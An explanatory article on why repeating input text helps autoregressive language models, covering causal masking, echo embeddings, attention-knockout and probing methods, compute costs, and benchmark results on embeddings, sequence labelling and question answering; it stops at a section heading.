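# Repeated context in autoregressive language models and what it shows about token representations

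## What can a token's representation contain, and what does repeating the text change?

Most current large language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, are autoregressive, meaning they process text from left to right and predict the next token at each position. Repeated context means giving such a model the same text twice in a single input, with the copies back to back or separated by a short phrase. Engineers who turn texts into vectors for search can take the vectors from the second copy, a method called echo embedding. Chatbots that answer without first writing out their reasoning are often more accurate when the question is pasted in twice. The second copy adds no new facts, so it is not obvious why either practice should help.

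Repeating a text lets the model build a second, improved representation of each word, because the whole text precedes the word's second occurrence. The representations in the first copy stay the same. Descriptions of the technique often don't make this distinction clear.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each adjust them. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is the token's representation, or hidden state, at that layer, so a token has one representation per layer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked with a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers.

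Leaving out some normalisation steps, a layer does this to the vector h at position i:

new hᵢ = old hᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ

The term mᵢ comes from a small feed-forward network (an MLP), whose only input is the vector at position i. The term aᵢ comes from attention, which is the only component that moves information between positions. The representation of "bank" can therefore get information from neighbouring words only through attention.

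Attention runs in several parallel units, or heads. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, where d is the length of those vectors. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

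αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

Both sums stop at i because of the causal mask, the rule that each position may read only from itself and earlier positions. The software applies the mask by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, which makes that position's weight zero. The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position at once, and without the mask each position could read the token it is supposed to predict.

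The hidden state at a word depends on that word and the context before it, a point also made in *Everyone Was Right* (2026), an analysis of how language models represent words. The representation can therefore contain information only from that text, and only experiments can show how much of that information it does contain.

### Why the first copy stays the same

Later text cannot change the vector at an earlier position, even if it repeats the earlier text exactly. Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Now suppose that, after some layer, the vectors at positions 1 to i are the same whether or not more text follows. The next layer's attention at position i uses only those vectors, and its MLP acts on position i alone, so the new vector at i is also the same. The same argument applies to every layer.

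In an autoregressive model, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) use this in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* to build test sentences that share an opening but end differently. When each sentence appears only once, "She loves summer" has the same representations in "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" as in "She loves summer for the warm evenings". An instruction placed before the first copy, such as "Rewrite the sentence:", does change that copy's representations, so a fair comparison has to keep the instruction the same.

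During ordinary text generation, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a key-value cache and reuses them for each new token. This works because appended text doesn't change earlier representations. If it did, every new token would make the whole cache out of date.

### "The bank was steep", twice

Take the sentence "The bank was steep" and suppose that each word is one token (and ignore the start marker that many models insert). Given twice, it fills eight positions:

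| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | bank | was | steep | The | bank | was | steep |

The representation of "bank" at position 2 can draw on only two tokens, "The" and "bank" itself, so the word might still mean a lender. Extra layers would not help, because "steep" comes later, at position 4. When "bank" appears again at position 6, its representation can draw on six tokens, including "steep", so it can reflect the meaning of a riverbank or a hillside. The repetition does not change the representation at position 2, which remains ambiguous.

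Counting the permitted pairs shows where the new connections are. One copy of four tokens has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 pairs in which one position may read from another or from itself. Two copies have 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. Sorted by copy, they look like this:

| | may read from the first copy | may read from the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Positions in the first copy** | 10 pairs (lower triangle) | 0 |
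| **Positions in the second copy** | 16 pairs (full square) | 10 pairs (lower triangle) |

Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write the same thing as a matrix of attention weights. With rows for the reading position and columns for the position it reads from, the matrix falls into four blocks:

A = [ A₁₁, 0 ; A₂₁, A₂₂ ]

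A₁₁ and A₂₂ are lower-triangular, as in any causal model. The zero block is there because the mask prevents the first copy from attending to the second. The second copy's new access to the text is all in A₂₁, where each word can attend to every word of the sentence, including those that come after it. Kukić and colleagues describe such a block as full-rank, but the mask only allows all its entries to be nonzero, which doesn't guarantee full rank. Each row of the whole matrix must also sum to 1, so in the second copy's rows, more weight in A₂₂ leaves less for A₂₁. A head may put nearly all the weight in A₂₂ and make little use of the new access.

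In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeating a sentence improves the representation of a word whose meaning depends on later text, as in "the bank of the river". They gave Llama 2 each sentence either once or twice and extracted the target word's representation, using the second copy when the sentence was repeated. They used the Word-in-Context test, in which the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They counted the answer as yes if the cosine similarity of the two representations (a measure of the angle between them) passed a threshold. Guessing gets 50 percent right on this test, and people get about 80. The single-copy representations reached 63.6 percent at their best layer and the second-copy representations 68.1, a difference of about 63 correct answers among 1,400 test items. BERT-large,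 an older and far smaller model without a causal mask, reached 71.0.

Some of the single-copy errors are unavoidable. Liu and colleagues report that 19.2 percent of the target verbs come first in their sentence. When the same word form opens both sentences of a pair, its two single-copy representations are identical and have a similarity of 1, so no threshold can separate matches from mismatches.

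The 4.5-point difference is hard to attribute to one cause, though. "Bank" at position 6 can attend to "steep", but it also sits at a different position, can attend to an earlier "bank", and spreads its attention over more tokens. Repeating the sentence is also not the only way to make the later words available. Liu and colleagues put a single copy into a prompt that ended by asking for the word's meaning "in one word:" and scored 72.7 percent using the representation of the final colon. The colon comes after the whole sentence, so the causal mask hides none of it.

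### Two copies are not a bidirectional model

When a prompt is repeated in a causal model, the tokens in the first copy, which are half of the total, can attend only to what they could before. The model therefore does not become bidirectional like BERT, in which every position attends to every other at every layer. Kukić and colleagues conclude that repetition "inherently makes decoders bidirectional" (decoders here being models with a causal mask), and Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, write that it "enables each prompt token to attend to every other prompt token". Taken literally, both statements are wrong.

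The claim is closer to true for the second copy, but two gaps remain. One is that the second copy attends to first-copy representations that were formed under the causal mask. In BERT, by the second layer, "bank" can attend to a representation of "was" that already includes information from "steep". In the repeated input, "bank" at position 6 attends to "was" at position 3, which had no access to "steep" at any layer. "Bank" has to get that information from "steep" at position 4, or indirectly from "The" at position 5, which could itself attend to position 4.

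The other gap is that the mask still applies inside the second copy. "Bank" is at position 6, so it cannot attend to the representations of "was" and "steep" at positions 7 and 8, which were computed with access to the complete sentence.

A third copy would partly close this gap, because its "bank" could read the "was" at position 7. Kukić and colleagues generalise this to k copies, which give k(k+1)/2 non-zero blocks. Of these, k(k−1)/2 are full squares, so the share of full squares is (k−1)/(k+1). This share is one third for two copies and one half for three, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The limit describes only what the mask permits, so it does not imply that a model with many copies computes what a bidirectional model would.

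A trained causal model can also be made to read in both directions by removing its mask and fine-tuning it to work without one. If repeating the input has the same effect, the two methods should score about the same, and in one comparison they did. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B for text embeddings and averaged its scores over a standard benchmark of 56 datasets. The ordinary causal model scored 63.98, the unmasked one 64.23 and the one with repeated input 64.68. Kukić and colleagues tested sequence labelling, in which the model tags each token, for instance as part of a person's name, and found a wider gap for Qwen3-1.7B. It averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100) of 79.7 with repeated input and 75.4 when fully unmasked. For Mistral-7B the scores were 83.8 and 83.3. They reported the best-scoring number of repetitions for each model, which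 favours repetition. A model trained with a mask also has to adapt when the mask is removed, so the lower scores for unmasking may reflect that disruption more than a lack of information.

### What the second copy costs

Before a language model generates any output, it processes its input in a stage called the prefill. The prefill handles all positions in parallel, whereas output tokens are generated one at a time. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) notes that a standard transformer processes a prompt of n tokens in one parallel pass, while a sequential model would need n steps, each dependent on the one before. Repeating the text adds work only to the prefill, so it can add little delay even when it requires much more computation.

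The computation follows from the pair count. One copy of n tokens has n(n+1)/2 readable pairs, and two copies have 2n(2n+1)/2 = n(2n+1). The ratio is

(4n + 2) / (n + 1)

which is 3.6 for the four-token sentence and 3.998 for a text of a thousand tokens. Long texts therefore need about four times the attention work. The key-value cache holds one entry per position, so it doubles.

Repeating a short prompt roughly doubles the total computation, even though it quadruples the attention computation between positions. The feed-forward networks and the projections that produce queries, keys and values process each position separately, so their computation only doubles, and on short prompts they make up nearly all of the total. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-3B with prompts averaging about 235 tokens. Full repetition raised the prefill from 1.549 trillion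 operations to 3.140 trillion, a factor of 2.03. If everything except the attention between positions exactly doubled, that attention was only one or two percent of the original computation. Its share grows with length, so the quadrupling becomes significant for long documents. Recurrent models avoid it because they read text through a running memory instead of comparing all pairs of positions. *Just read twice* (2024) applies repetition to such models.

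Leviathan and colleagues measured the response times of seven commercial models through their providers' interfaces in February and March 2025. Repetition did not increase the delay, except on Anthropic's models with very long requests. They warn that network conditions affect such timings. Kukić and colleagues, who ran Mistral-7B themselves, offset the extra computation by using only the first 23 of its 32 layers. With three copies of the text, the model then ran at 0.98 times its normal speed. Repeating the text once still adds work during generation, because the model must read a cache twice as long for each output token. To avoid this, Leviathan and colleagues propose, as future work, discarding the first copy's cache entries after the prefill.

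### Tools for looking inside

The causal mask determines what information a token's representation can contain. Researchers mostly use three methods to find out which information is actually there and whether the model uses it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from token representations. If it succeeds on new examples, the representations contain information about that property. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* describes probes trained to recover earlier tokens from a later one, such as "Star" from the representation of "Wars" in "Star Wars". The researchers expected the last token of a name to contain information about the tokens before it, but they found a pronounced erasing effect, even though the attention mask allows "Wars" to attend to "Star". Probing is correlational, so a probe can detect information that plays no part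 in the model's answer.

The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix to decode an intermediate layer's representation into words, skipping the remaining layers, and it needs no training. *What do your logits know?* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. When Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's layer-40 representation of "Iron Man" this way, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) acknowledges that the lens can be brittle on some models. It also cautions against relying on cosine similarity, the measure in the Word-in-Context test above, because two senses of a word can lie at a small angle to each other and still be easy for a trained probe to separate.

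In attention knockout, researchers block chosen positions from reading chosen others at some layers, by setting the relevant attention mask entries to minus infinity, and measure how the output changes. Geva and colleagues used it on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Blocking the last position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60 percent.

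An attention knockout between two positions blocks only the direct path between them. In the doubled sentence, if "bank" at position 6 can't attend to "steep" at position 4, "The" at position 5 can still attend to "steep" and pass that information on to "bank". Blocking all sixteen pairs of A₂₁ at every layer removes the indirect paths too. The second copy can then attend only to itself, like a single copy that starts at position 5.

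## Do the representations in the second copy carry information from later words?

The causal mask lets each word in the second copy attend to all of the first, but a trained model might make little use of this. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and once a sentence has begun to repeat, copying is enough to predict it. A model could copy well and still have a representation of the second "bank" that is about as ambiguous as that of the first.

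Springer and colleagues, who introduced echo embeddings in 2024, also devised a direct test of whether later words reach the second copy's representations.

### Pooling only the shared opening

Each test sentence has an opening A and an ending B. The query is [A, B], and two other sentences share its opening word for word:

q = [A, B], s⁺ = [A, B⁺], s⁻ = [A, B⁻]

B⁺ is a paraphrase of B, while B⁻ has a different meaning. For the query "She loves summer but dislikes the heat", s⁺ might be "She loves summer but can't stand hot days" and s⁻ might be "She loves summer for the warm evenings". GPT-4 wrote the actual sentences.

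The researchers gave each sentence to Mistral-7B twice, in a prompt that told the model to rewrite it and then supplied the same sentence as the rewritten version. They averaged the final-layer vectors of the A tokens in the second copy, leaving out the B tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between the query's average and those of the other two sentences. The two similarities are equal by construction in the first copy, but in the second the query was typically closer to s⁺.

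The ending can have affected those averages only through attention. A model that processed "She loves summer" a second time without access to the ending would produce the same vectors for all three sentences, so extra computation can't explain the result. Endings of different lengths do shift the position of the second copy slightly, which might alter the vectors a little, but there is no reason to expect that to make the paraphrase more similar to the original. So the second copy does carry information about later words. The result doesn't show how much, and because a paraphrase also tends to share words with the original, some of the similarity may come from vocabulary more than from meaning.

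### Where the missing information matters

A text embedding normally averages over all the tokens, including the ending, so the ending is never wholly absent from it. To see why a single copy can still go wrong, suppose that the opening and the ending are equally long, and that their average vectors a and b have length 1 and lie at right angles. Take a second sentence with the same opening and a different ending b′, also at right angles to a. The cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings is then

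½ (1 + b·b′)

If the endings are completely unrelated, b·b′ is 0, but the sentences still have a similarity of 0.5. Real vectors won't give exactly these values, but the shared opening inflates their similarity in the same way.

A bound in Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, leads to the same conclusion from another direction. They follow how far a small change to the input at position i can spread through the layers, treating the attention weights as fixed. Write Wⱼᵢ for the share of position j's final vector that traces back to position i, with each row of W summing to 1. The effect on the average of n tokens is then at most

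(K/n) (W₁ᵢ + W₂ᵢ + … + Wₙᵢ)

where K depends on the depth of the model. Under a causal mask Wⱼᵢ is zero whenever j comes before i. The first word can therefore contribute to all n terms, while the last word contributes to one, which caps its effect at K/n. If the average runs over the second copy instead, the last word of the first copy can reach all n of the pooled tokens. These are ceilings on influence, and a model may stay far below them.

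Springer and colleagues tested the practical consequence with two sentence structures. The task in both is to pick which of two candidates is closer in meaning to the query, now using the average over the whole sentence:

| Structure | Query | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | [A, B] | [A⁺, B⁺] | [A⁺, B⁻] |
| S2 | [A, B] | [A⁺, B⁺] | [A⁻, B⁺] |

The candidates differ in their endings in S1 and in their openings in S2. The paper's prose reverses this at one point, but its formulas and results fit the table. For S1, the researchers told GPT-4 to write openings of fewer than ten words and endings of at least ten. The wrong answer had to repeat the query's opening exactly, while the right answer had to reword it. One example starts "I like to eat apples and bananas" and continues with the speaker either hating or enjoying every other fruit.

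Single-copy embeddings did badly on S1, and second-copy embeddings did well. S2 is the control, because its early words already differ and a model can tell the candidates apart without later context. If repetition worked through some general benefit, such as extra processing, it should help on S2 too. Both kinds of embedding did well on S2, which counts against a large general benefit, though a small one could go unnoticed on a task that both methods already handle.

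The last token of a single copy can also attend to the entire sentence, and using it alone gave high accuracy on S1, though somewhat lower than the second copy's. When one random token was appended to each sentence, last-token accuracy fell sharply, while the average over the second copy stayed accurate.

They then looked for the same error in real sentences that people had rated for similarity. Using a separate embedding model, they picked the 10% of pairs with the most similar first halves and the 10% with the most similar second halves. Single-copy embeddings overestimated similarity more in the first group than in the second, while second-copy embeddings showed no such difference. Two datasets, BIOSSES and STS22, did not fit this pattern. BIOSSES is small enough that chance could explain the exception, but the researchers had no explanation for STS22. The pair whose score repetition corrected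 most in one dataset was "The best thing you can do is to know your stuff" and "The best thing to do is to overcome the fussiness", which human raters had given 0 out of 5.

### Benchmark scores without training

Springer and colleagues ran a broader test on 26 datasets from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of embedding tasks, without changing the models' weights. The table gives the scores with mean pooling and with a rival method that asks the model to sum up the text in one word and takes the last token's vector.

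| Task | Mistral-7B, one copy | Mistral-7B, second copy | Mistral-7B, one-word prompt | LLaMA-2-7B, one copy | LLaMA-2-7B, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 58.21 | 64.06 | 66.01 | 56.61 | 61.64 |
| Pair classification | 73.87 | 75.26 | 81.82 | 68.46 | 66.29 |
| Clustering | 23.85 | 27.02 | 26.48 | 23.22 | 25.11 |
| Retrieval | 20.35 | 23.61 | 19.13 | 18.63 | 16.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 56.97 | 72.40 | 70.13 | 56.49 | 66.18 |
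| Reranking | 54.44 | 60.00 | 66.24 | 53.26 | 56.35 |
| Reported average | 45.88 | 55.07 | 54.96 | 44.65 | 50.26 |

Repetition raised Mistral's average across the 26 datasets by 9.2 points. Much of that gain comes from the ten sentence similarity datasets, whose average rose by 15.4 points. No other category gained more than six points. If all six categories counted equally, the overall gain would be 5.8 points.

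In the paper's own table, LLaMA-2-7B lost 2.5 points on retrieval and 2.2 on pair classification when it used the second copy. These losses contradict the paper's description of the improvement as consistent across every category, model and size. The larger LLaMA-2-13B did gain in every category, and its average rose from 45.15 to 55.60.

The one-word prompt is a more serious problem for treating these scores as evidence about token representations. It has no second copy, so the early words keep their incomplete representations, yet its average score came within 0.11 points of the second copy's. Its last token comes after the whole text and can draw information from all of it, like the colon that beat repetition in the Word-in-Context test. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the early words' representations have improved. Repetition was more reliable, however, because rewording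 its prompt hardly changed the scores, while rewording the one-word prompt changed them a good deal.

Later reruns have not settled which of the two is better. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 32 MTEB datasets. Repetition scored higher on LLaMA-2-7B (47.28 to 44.57), about the same on LLaMA-2-13B (43.72 to 43.54), and lower on Mistral-7B (43.23 to 46.25).

The same paper also tries putting later words first by reversing the text. "The little dog is chasing a cat" becomes "cat a chasing is dog little The", so "dog" follows "cat" and "chasing". The method runs the model once on each version with a one-word prompt and averages the two vectors. On seven sentence-similarity datasets with LLaMA-2-7B, this raised the score from 74.88 to 78.69. Averaging the results of two differently worded prompts on the normal text helped much less, so the gain doesn't come simply from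 combining two vectors.

Reversal also helped when Lin and colleagues added it to echo embeddings, raising the score from 75.17 to 79.05. This would be surprising if the second copy already gave every word its full context. Either the model uses only part of the information available in the first copy, or reversal helps for some other reason. The results from randomly shuffling the words fit both explanations. Averaging in a shuffled version raised the one-word score from 74.88 to 76.74, about half the gain from reversal. Shuffling gives many words access to words that used to come later, but it also destroys the grammar and makes the second vector differ from the first in ways that have little to do with context.

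### What remains after fine-tuning

Embedding models used in practice go through contrastive fine-tuning, which moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. Repetition helps much less after this training. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B scores given earlier differ by only 0.7 points between one copy and two. Both scores use the last token's representation, and that token can attend to every word even without repetition. Springer and colleagues were surprised that any gap remained and offered two hypotheses to explain it, which they did not test.

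One possible explanation is that the last token depends on the representations of earlier tokens. It can attend to "bank", but in a single copy the representation of "bank" was computed without "steep". Repetition would then improve the final vector indirectly, by improving the representations the last token attends to. The fine-tuned scores with mean pooling are consistent with this explanation. Mean pooling includes the early words in the embedding directly, and the gap is larger, 64.22 against 62.96.

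The other hypothesis is that last-token embeddings of a single copy are so poor before fine-tuning, with an average of 32.52, that training may never fully make up for it. But last-token embeddings of repeated text start almost as low, at 36.60, so this explanation requires a four-point advantage to last through training on about 1.5 million examples.

Removing the causal mask should help decide between the hypotheses, because it gives the earlier tokens their full context without adding a second copy. If incomplete early representations were the whole problem, this should close the gap, but it closed only about a third of it. That result doesn't rule out the first hypothesis, because the disruption from losing the mask could hide a benefit from better context.

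Springer and colleagues also addressed the objection that training on two copies takes twice as much compute. They report that after 280 of 720 training steps, the repeated-input model already scored above the fully trained single-copy model. This answer is weaker than it sounds because they also found that scores on many tasks fell as training went on, so a shorter run might have improved the single-copy model's scores too.

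These differences are all small compared with the effect training data can have. E5-mistral-7b used ordinary single-copy embeddings from the same base model but was trained on high-quality synthetic data. It scored 66.63 on the same benchmark, about two points more than the repeated-input model.

### Blocking the second copy's access to the first

The comparisons so far change the prompt, the pooling or the training. Ding and colleagues changed only which positions could attend to which. Their baseline was an echo embedding with mean pooling. They scored it on four sentence-similarity tasks by how well its ranking of sentence pairs agreed with human ratings. They do not name the model they used.

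| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra blocking | 68.00 |
| First copy blocked from attending to the second | 67.89 |
| Second copy blocked from attending to the first | 54.25 |

Blocking the second copy's access to the first lowered performance by 13.75 points, even though the input length and the number of positions processed stayed the same. The benefit of repetition therefore requires access to the first copy, and longer input and more computation do not produce it by themselves.

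The middle row is a poor control. In a causal model the first copy can't attend to the second, so that condition should not have changed the score at all. The tiny drop of 0.11 suggests that the description of what was blocked is not quite accurate. A better control would block an equal number of other connections. Blocking attention to the first copy forces all the attention weight onto the few remaining tokens, and that disturbance may cause some of the damage.

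The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of later words from the effect of rereading earlier ones. When "bank" at position 6 loses access to the first copy, it loses the later word "steep", but also the first copy's "The" and "bank". A narrower block could separate the two effects by letting each word in the second copy attend to the first copy only up to and including the same word. The rest of the first copy and any phrase between the copies would be blocked. Information from later words could not reach the word indirectly either, because every position it can still attend to has the same restriction or is in the first copy, where the causal mask already applies. If the score fell to around 54 under this block, the gain would come from later words, whereas a score that stayed near 68 would mean it comes from rereading the earlier ones.

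### Longer texts and models that already read both ways

Ding and colleagues wanted a replacement for repetition that takes less compute. Their method gives each sentence of a document a placeholder token. Between layers, it copies the vector of the sentence's last token into that placeholder and into another at the start of the input. Every word can then attend to a summary of what comes later, and the document appears only once.

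In their comparisons, echo embeddings did worse than plain averaging on quite a few retrieval tasks. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-1.5B on seven search datasets, and for all three models repetition improved the ranking score on the same five and lowered it on the other two, ArguAna and SciFact. With Mistral-7B, the SciFact score fell from 42.10 to 28.93. On four collections of long documents, such as meeting transcripts and television scripts, Gemma2-9B did worse with repetition every time, and at a limit of 8,192 tokens its score on the scripts dropped from 66.69 to 28.52. Mistral-7B did better with repetition on two of the four collections and worse on the other two.

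The placeholder method did well on many of these tasks but scored only 53.64 on sentence similarity, where echo embeddings reached 64.46. Both methods give early words access to later ones, so evidently that access isn't enough to make a good embedding, and the form of the later context matters too.

The researchers also applied repetition to NV-Embed-v2, an embedding model built from Mistral-7B with its causal mask removed. Every word can already attend to every other, so a second copy adds no new access to the text. The model was also not fine-tuned on doubled input. Repetition lowered its scores on all three datasets they tried, including a set of financial questions where the score fell from 62.63 to 48.35. This is roughly the result to expect if repetition helps mainly by working around the mask.

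### Labelling every word

A text embedding can draw on the whole text despite the causal mask if it is taken from the last token. In sequence labelling, however, each token's label has to come from that token's own representation. In "Washington signed the treaty", a causal model has to label "Washington" before it has processed the rest of the sentence. Labelling is therefore a more direct test of whether individual token representations improve.

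Kukić and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four labelling tasks: names in news reports, opinions about features of restaurants, details in requests to banks and hotels, and words that signal events. They took the labels from the last copy of the text. These are the average F1 scores over the four tasks, each from five training runs:

| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies | 9 copies | 1 copy, mask removed |
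|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 73.5 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 79.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 70.5 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 72.8 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.4 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.9 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.3 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.9 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 78.9 |

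The second copy added between 8 and 15 points. All of these models scored below RoBERTa with one copy, and all but Qwen3-1.7B scored above it with two. RoBERTa, which has no causal mask and about 0.35 billion parameters, scored 78.5.

The last column helps to separate the effect of later context from that of extra computation, because removing the mask lets each word attend to later words without making the input longer. Depending on the model, this change alone produced between 70 and 102 percent of the improvement from the second copy. For these fine-tuned models, later context can therefore account for most of the gain from repetition, without much contribution from extra computation. Some models still did better with repetition, Qwen3-1.7B by almost three points. That difference could come from extra computation, or from disruption to the model when the mask is removed. Disruption is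 plausible because removing the mask from only the middle third of the layers usually worked better than removing it from all of them.

Kukić and colleagues found that scores mostly levelled off at three to five copies. No model gained more than 1.5 points beyond its two-copy score, Gemma2-9B gained only 0.02, and many of the later changes are no larger than the reported uncertainty of about a point. Their claim that performance improves with each repetition is therefore too strong. They also found that further copies rarely do much harm, whereas earlier work on whole-text tasks had reported no benefit or a loss.

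To explain this difference, they hypothesize that each extra copy adds capacity by giving the model more processing for each token, which is useful when a task needs a separate decision about every token. They argue that a whole-text embedding needs less processing because each token already holds a compressed version of everything before it. They also point out that the earlier studies added copies without training, and that a model may need fine-tuning to learn to use them. The labelling models differ from the earlier ones in both task and training, so comparing them can't separate these two explanations. Fine-tuning a sentence-embedding model on three or five copies would help to do so. Extra copies also improve the context available to each word, so any benefit may not come from processing alone.

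If missing context weakens the representations, the earliest positions should be affected most, because they have the least to attend to. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) studied models that process images as a sequence of patches, and compared how accurately probes could identify what each patch shows with and without a causal mask. The mask lowered probe accuracy by 14.4 percentage points for the first patch, 10.8 for the second and 8.6 for the third. These losses shrink in the expected order, although image patches aren't words and the study didn't repeat any input.

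### Embedding methods in 2026

Echo embeddings remain an easy way to get a usable embedding from an unmodified model, but they are no longer close to the best available. Lin and colleagues say that their training-free method, which outscored echo embeddings, does not match dedicated models trained on large datasets. They name KaLM-Embedding, Gemini Embedding and Qwen3 Embedding as the leaders and attribute their performance to large curated and synthetic datasets and careful engineering.

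Developers who want full context in a fine-tuned model often remove the causal mask. *LLM2Vec* (2024) describes a method in which the mask is removed and the model is first trained to predict hidden tokens, so that it adapts to two-way attention before it is trained to produce embeddings. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models for searching images of documents, reports a substantial improvement from switching to two-way attention.

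Some recent models still use the causal mask, though. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), a model for online shopping, keeps it and takes the vector of an end marker placed after the text. In *Learn Before Represent* (2026), the causal version even beat the two-way version after a training stage that taught the model to compress text into a few tokens from left to right. The paper suggests that removing the mask at that point broke this skill. The result may well be specific to that training method.

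Repetition is still used as a small adjustment to trained systems. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) tested it in a reranker, a model that reads a search query and a passage and scores how well they match. Placing the query both before and after the passage raised the average ranking score from 0.641 to 0.647.

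## When does repeating a prompt improve a model's answers?

An embedding is computed directly from the token representations, so better representations improve it. An answer depends on them less directly. The model generates its first answer token from the last position of the prompt, which can attend to every word even when the prompt appears only once. Repetition might therefore improve the earlier words' representations without changing the answers.

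### Re-reading the question

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested repetition with a template that contains the question, the words "Read the question again:", the question a second time, and an instruction on answer format. A second version adds "Let's think step by step" to get the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The tasks were maths word problems, commonsense and science questions, and small puzzles such as working out whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone.

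For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, the average rose in every category:

| Task | Gain without a reasoning prompt | Gain with "step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 3.81 points | 2.22 points |
| Commonsense and science | 2.51 points | 1.23 points |
| Puzzles | 1.85 points | 5.25 points |

One of their examples shows an error that re-reading can fix. Wendi feeds each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day, split into three meals, and the problem asks how much she needs for the last meal. With one copy of the problem, ChatGPT took the three cups as the amount per meal and answered 60, but with two copies it took them as the daily total and correctly answered 20. The words "three cups" come before the sentence about three meals, so the result fits the idea that the second copy helps by adding later context. But this is a single example that the researchers picked,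 and ChatGPT was reasoning step by step, so every word it wrote could attend to the whole problem even with one copy.

ChatGPT's results were less consistent than davinci's. Re-reading raised 13 of its 14 scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but only seven of 14 when it didn't. The largest loss was 4.33 points on AQuA, or 11 of its 254 algebra questions. Xu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had been trained on some of these datasets together with worked solutions, and that an extra instruction disrupted what it had learned. ChatGPT often wrote out its reasoning without being asked, and it scored 77.79 percent on the school maths problems of GSM8K, compared with 19.48 for davinci. So the prompts without "step by step" did not reliably produce direct answers.

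Repeating the question with the phrase "Read the question again:" raised ChatGPT's GSM8K score by 1.66 points, or 22 more correct answers on 1,319 problems. Without the phrase, repeating the question raised the score by 0.30 points, or 4 more correct answers. Some of the benefit of re-reading may therefore come from the instruction rather than the second copy.

### Why another study found no gain

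Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, gave five models 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets and included each question one, three or five times. In their standard layout, the question followed the passage. Some scores rose by as much as six points, but across all models, datasets and layouts, the researchers found no significant tendency for any number of repetitions to rank above the others (p = 0.70).

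The two studies repeated different parts of the prompt. Xu and colleagues repeated maths word problems, which contain all the facts needed to solve them, so they repeated nearly the entire prompt. In Shaier and colleagues' reading comprehension tests, the facts were in a passage that appeared only once, and only the question was repeated. Because the passage comes before every copy of the question, its words have the same representations whether the question appears once or five times. Even a single copy of the question can attend to the whole passage, so repetition only lets the early words of a short question, such as "When is the next Deadpool movie being released?", attend to its later words.

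This doesn't explain all of their results, though. Another layout put the question both before and after the passage, so the passage's words could attend to it, but this did not help. With one copy of the question in each place, the five models averaged 56.0 percent accuracy on HotPotQA, 94.2 on SQuAD and 69.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 56.2, 95.8 and 69.2 with a single copy after the passage.

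They also tried prompts containing only the question, without the passage. GPT-4o-mini's and DeepSeek-V3's scores changed by at most one point on any dataset. Leviathan and colleagues later reported gains for both models, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. More likely, short factual questions leave little room for improvement because the model either can recall the fact or can't.

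The overall test could also have missed an effect that only some models show. Without a passage, five copies of the question raised Llama-3.1's accuracy from 24 to 30 percent on HotPotQA, from 31 to 33 on SQuAD and from 38 to 41 on Natural Questions. Mistral 7B gained nothing on HotPotQA and lost a point on each of the other two. Shaier and colleagues also didn't test two copies of the question in a row, which worked best in most of Xu and colleagues' tests.

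### Seventy comparisons

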